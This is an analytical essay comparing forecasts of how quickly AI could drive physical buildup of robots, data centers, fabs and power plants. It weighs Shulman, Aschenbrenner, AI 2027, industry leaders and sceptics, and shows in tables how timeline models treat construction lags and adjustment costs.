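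The first year of the buildup is harder to believe. A million robots a month is 12 million a year, and the factories reach that rate only a year after AI surpasses people. Denain and Rivière consider 5 to 10 million humanoids a year plausible three years after demand surges, but their estimate leaves out superintelligent managers and robots that build robots, and the scenario includes robots other than humanoids too. Makers of precision gearboxes can now supply about 500,000 humanoids a year. To reach Shulman's billion robots a year, they would have to increase production 2,000-fold, unless engineers designed robots that didn't need those gearboxes.

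Shulman and the AI Futures Project both compare the switch to the Second World War, when American car factories began making weapons, which Shulman noted took several years. Both expect the switch to go faster with superhuman AI in charge, but that is a judgment about AI management that the wartime record can't confirm.

### Building quickly without robots

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, expected very fast construction even without robots. In Situational Awareness' *Racing to the Trillion-Dollar Cluster* (2024), he extended the growth of AI training to 2030 and asked whether the United States could build enough data centers and power plants to keep up. Some of his dates have now passed:

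| What he forecast | Forecast | Result or later projection |
|---|---|---|
| Largest AI data center, 2024 | 100,000 H100s, 0.1 gigawatts | Colossus: 100,000 H100s, about 0.14 gigawatts |
| Largest AI data center, 2026 | Equivalent of 1 million H100s, 1 gigawatt | Colossus 2: equivalent of 1.1 million H100s, about 1 gigawatt |
| Largest AI data center, 2028 | Equivalent of 10 million H100s, 10 gigawatts | Hyperion, early 2028: equivalent of 4.1 million H100s, about 2 gigawatts (projected) |
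| Yearly electricity use, 2030 | About 4,250 terawatt-hours for AI | About 1,000 terawatt-hours for all data centers (IEA forecast) |

The 2024 figure was barely a forecast, since xAI was already working on Colossus when he published it, but his 2026 forecast was almost exactly right. If the largest site's computing capacity keeps doubling every ten months, it will reach the equivalent of about 9 million H100s at the end of 2028, close to the 10 million he forecast. It would need only about half the power he expected, because newer chips do more computation per watt.

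His forecast for AI's total electricity use looks much too high. He expected AI to use as much electricity in 2030 as the United States generated in 2024, but the IEA expects the world's data centers together to use less than a quarter of that.

Aschenbrenner estimated that a 100-gigawatt data center running on natural gas would need about 1,200 new wells. At about three wells per rig per month, 40 rigs could drill them in ten months. He thought the large gas plants would take about two years to build and called the remaining barriers "entirely self-made", meaning climate commitments, permits and utility regulation.

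A 2026 blog post, *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, credits Aschenbrenner with identifying power as the main constraint before most of the industry did, but reports that lead times for large turbines have reached six years. His two-year estimate covered construction but not the wait for turbines. He had recognized that making enough turbines would be harder than drilling for gas, but thought that roughly $100 billion would solve the problem. The three main manufacturers expected to earn about that much from five years of turbine sales, so his plan would have needed all the turbines they made in those five years.

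xAI's projection for Colossus 2 was also too optimistic, but only by about four months. A delay of that size matters little if the question is whether AI will spread over years or decades. A six-year wait for turbines matters much more.

### What the heads of AI companies expect

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, suggested in his 2025 essay *The Gentle Singularity* that people might have to make the first million humanoid robots in the usual way. He wrote that robots could then run the whole supply chain, from mining to trucking to factory work, and build more robots, chip fabs and data centers. He gave no build time or doubling time, so the idea is hard to test. One million humanoids is more than 60 times the number manufacturers made in 2025.

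Moll and Imas (2026) report in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* that Elon Musk has endorsed a prediction by the Anthropic researcher Sholto Douglas of "economic doublings" in the 2030s. They interpret this as growth of 100 percent a year, though the phrase doesn't specify how long each doubling would take. Shulman warned in 2023 that Tesla's humanoid robot might take much longer than Musk had said, as Musk's other products had.

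Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, paid more attention to physical limits in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. He argued that even a very intelligent system has to wait for experiments, hardware and people, and that laws and habits can slow it further. He expected AI to get around many of these limits over time, for example by designing better experiments, so he thought it could bring 50 to 100 years of progress in biology within 5 to 10 years. The essay doesn't estimate how long a fab or power plant would take to build. Moll and Imas cite a later statement by Amodei that AI could raise economic growth to 10 to 15 percent a year, which would double the economy in five to seven years. That is much slower than in Shulman's forecast.

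All three executives benefit when investors expect AI to grow quickly, so their statements are better evidence of what their companies will try to do than of how long it will take. Amodei's remarks about physical limits deserve somewhat more weight because they counter the impression that his product will change everything at once.

### Reasons to expect slower change

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to spread over decades. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they distinguish three steps: inventing a method, making useful products with it, and getting people to use those products. In one of their examples, factory owners gained little from replacing a steam engine with an electric motor until they had also rearranged the factory and the work in it, which took decades.

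Faster construction would have shortened only part of that delay, because owners first had to learn which layouts worked. More capable AI might find a good layout much sooner, perhaps by simulating the factory. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is strongest where people must change how they work or where mistakes are dangerous. It applies less to a new factory that a company designs for robots from the start.

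Economists Ben Moll and Alex Imas are more optimistic about AI's abilities but also expect long delays. They consider GDP growth above 10 percent a year extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years and suggest 4 to 5 percent as a reasonable baseline, which would double the economy in 14 to 18 years. A forecast of total GDP doesn't rule out much faster growth in robot production or data centers.

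Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) gives a reason permits might matter more as AI improves. It argues that AI could produce a century's worth of new technology in a decade, but that many institutions would keep their usual schedules. If technology advanced ten times as fast, as much progress would happen during a one-year review as happens in ten years at today's pace. The review would still take a year, but it would make up a larger share of the total delay.

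The next table shows how fully each forecast covers three common causes of delay. "Mentioned" means the author discusses the problem without estimating how much time it would add.

| Forecast | Pace | How it would happen | Permits | Tools and suppliers | Raw materials |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shulman | Robots double in under a year, then within months | Car factories switch to robots | Left out | Higher cost included, delay left out | Mentioned |
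| Aschenbrenner | Gas plants in two years, 100-gigawatt data center by 2030 | Huge investment and looser rules | Said to turn a few years into a decade | Cost estimated, queue left out | Gas supply estimated |
| AI 2027 | Robot economy doubles in about a year | AI runs special economic zones | Governments waive them | Assumes factories can convert quickly | Mentioned |
| Altman | None given | Robots run the supply chain | Left out | Mentioned | Mentioned |
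| Amodei | No build times | AI gradually finds ways around limits | Mentioned | Mentioned | Left out |
| Narayanan and Kapoor | Decades | Organizations adapt step by step | Mentioned | Mentioned | Left out |

The optimistic forecasts tend to assume that permits aren't needed, and none of them includes suppliers' backlogs. The forecasts of slower progress are based mostly on how people and organizations behave, and they don't calculate how long construction takes either. Neither group has shown how long the first AI-planned fab would take to build.

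### How timeline models represent building delays

Formal timeline models estimate when AI will reach a given level of ability, usually from growth in computing power and improvements in software. Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, written by one of the scenario's authors, separates two kinds of bottleneck. A shortage of computing power slows AI research, while factory build times and regulation slow the use of AI in the economy. A model can represent the first kind well and still be of little use for predicting when AI will be widely used.

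The simplest way to include construction time in a forecast is as a fixed lag. Davidson's 2023 compute-centric model uses one for the time between designing a better chip and having it in use. The lag stays the same even when the AI in the model has become much better at engineering.

*GATE* (2025), a model from Epoch AI, links AI progress to the whole economy. Computing power determines which tasks AI can do, automation raises output, and investors respond by paying for more computing. The model uses adjustment costs instead of a lag, which makes fast expansion more expensive than slow expansion, as when a real company pays for overtime or express delivery. But it doesn't explicitly include serial delays, where one step can't start until another has finished. Investors in the model can therefore expand at almost any speed if they expect large enough profits.

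A third option is to assume that the lag shrinks as AI improves. Forethought thinks this could happen if AI invents faster ways to build. In one of its scenarios, better software and chip designs aren't enough to accelerate AI progress, so acceleration depends on new fabs. At first, progress is only about as fast as it was from 2020 to 2024, because the fabs take so long to build. It then accelerates until AI capabilities double within months.

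For example, suppose AI that can do most jobs arrives in January 2028, and wide use requires eight times as many chips as exist then, which is three doublings. Suppose also that adjustment costs add 50 percent to the price of new capacity for each doubling per year. If investors will pay twice the normal price, they can afford two doublings a year.

| How the model treats construction | Time needed | Wide use begins |
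|---|---|---|
| No delay | None | January 2028 |
| Adjustment costs | 3 doublings at 2 a year = 1.5 years | July 2029 |
| Fixed lag, all projects start at once | 2 years | January 2030 |
| Shrinking lag, each doubling needs the one before | 2 + 1 + 0.5 = 3.5 years | July 2031 |
| Fixed lag, each doubling needs the one before | 2 + 2 + 2 = 6 years | January 2034 |

The capability arrives on the same day in every row, but the start of wide use varies by up to six years. If investors were willing to pay three times the normal price, wide use in the second row would begin in October 2028. More money wouldn't change the date in the last three rows.

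Real projects have both adjustment costs and lags. xAI paid heavily to open its first data center sooner, as in a model with adjustment costs. A new fab's yield ramp behaves more like a lag, because wafers take months to go through the process however much the owner pays. A model with only adjustment costs will therefore work better for data centers than for fabs. The table also shows that starting all the projects at once saves more time (four years) than shortening the lag by building faster (two and a half years).

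Some economic forecasts do not model construction. Anthropic's scenarios for the US economy up to 2030 depend mainly on how many tasks AI affects, how widely people use it, how much it improves each task, and how often it replaces workers instead of helping them. Modelers could still account for a chip shortage by assuming lower use, but they would first have to estimate how much the shortage reduces use.

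### How the AI 2027 forecasts have changed

In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), who co-wrote AI 2027, found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress was running at about 65 percent of the predicted pace. By July they had raised the figure to about 75 percent. Growth in computing, the prediction closest to construction, was mostly on pace.

Their expected dates then moved earlier and are again close to the scenario's original dates. Between January and April 2026, Kokotajlo's median forecast for AI that can replace a leading company's programmers moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, according to AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026) that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slowed down.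 They gave a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI able to automate all office work would arrive before 2028.

The main reason was the evaluation group METR's estimate of how much faster Anthropic was making progress. Lifland and colleagues used it to calculate that AI had sped up this work by a factor of 1.7. The estimate is about AI research and doesn't show that anyone can build a robot factory sooner. If the capability comes a year earlier and construction takes as long as before, wide use also comes a year earlier, and the gap between them stays the same. The gap could even grow, because suppliers would have one year less to expand before demand surges.

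The scenario's factories and economic zones don't appear until 2028, so nobody can check that part yet. The AI Futures Project's later scenario, *AI 2040*, is a recommendation in which governments delay superintelligence until 2040. Its economy still roughly doubles every year, according to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, so the group evidently still expects very fast building once AI and robots can do most of the work.

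### Whether the forecasts support one another

Shulman, the AI Futures Project, Binder, and Davidson and Hadshar all arrive at an early doubling time of about a year or less. Their work overlaps, so these are not four separate confirmations. Shulman told the Dwarkesh Podcast that Davidson's compute-centric report grew out of Shulman's own earlier work and that he had advised on it. The AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, says it basically agrees with the account of the industrial explosion from Forethought, where Davidson works. Binder thanks Davidson for comments on *The AI Industrial Explosion*.

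Reading one another's drafts can help people correct mistakes, but it can also lead them to make the same ones. All four estimates assume that AI and robots can do nearly all the work, and none includes the time buyers wait for suppliers. If either choice is wrong, all four estimates will be wrong in the same direction. Binder's estimate adds the most to the others because it uses detailed industry data that they don't. It could have identified a large industry that needs too much capital for output to double in about a year, but it found none.

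The forecasters who expect slow change all rely on how earlier technologies spread, but none of those technologies could plan a factory or train its workers. That history is a good guide to the first years after AGI, when people will still do most of the building with existing equipment, but it becomes less reliable as robots take over more of the work.
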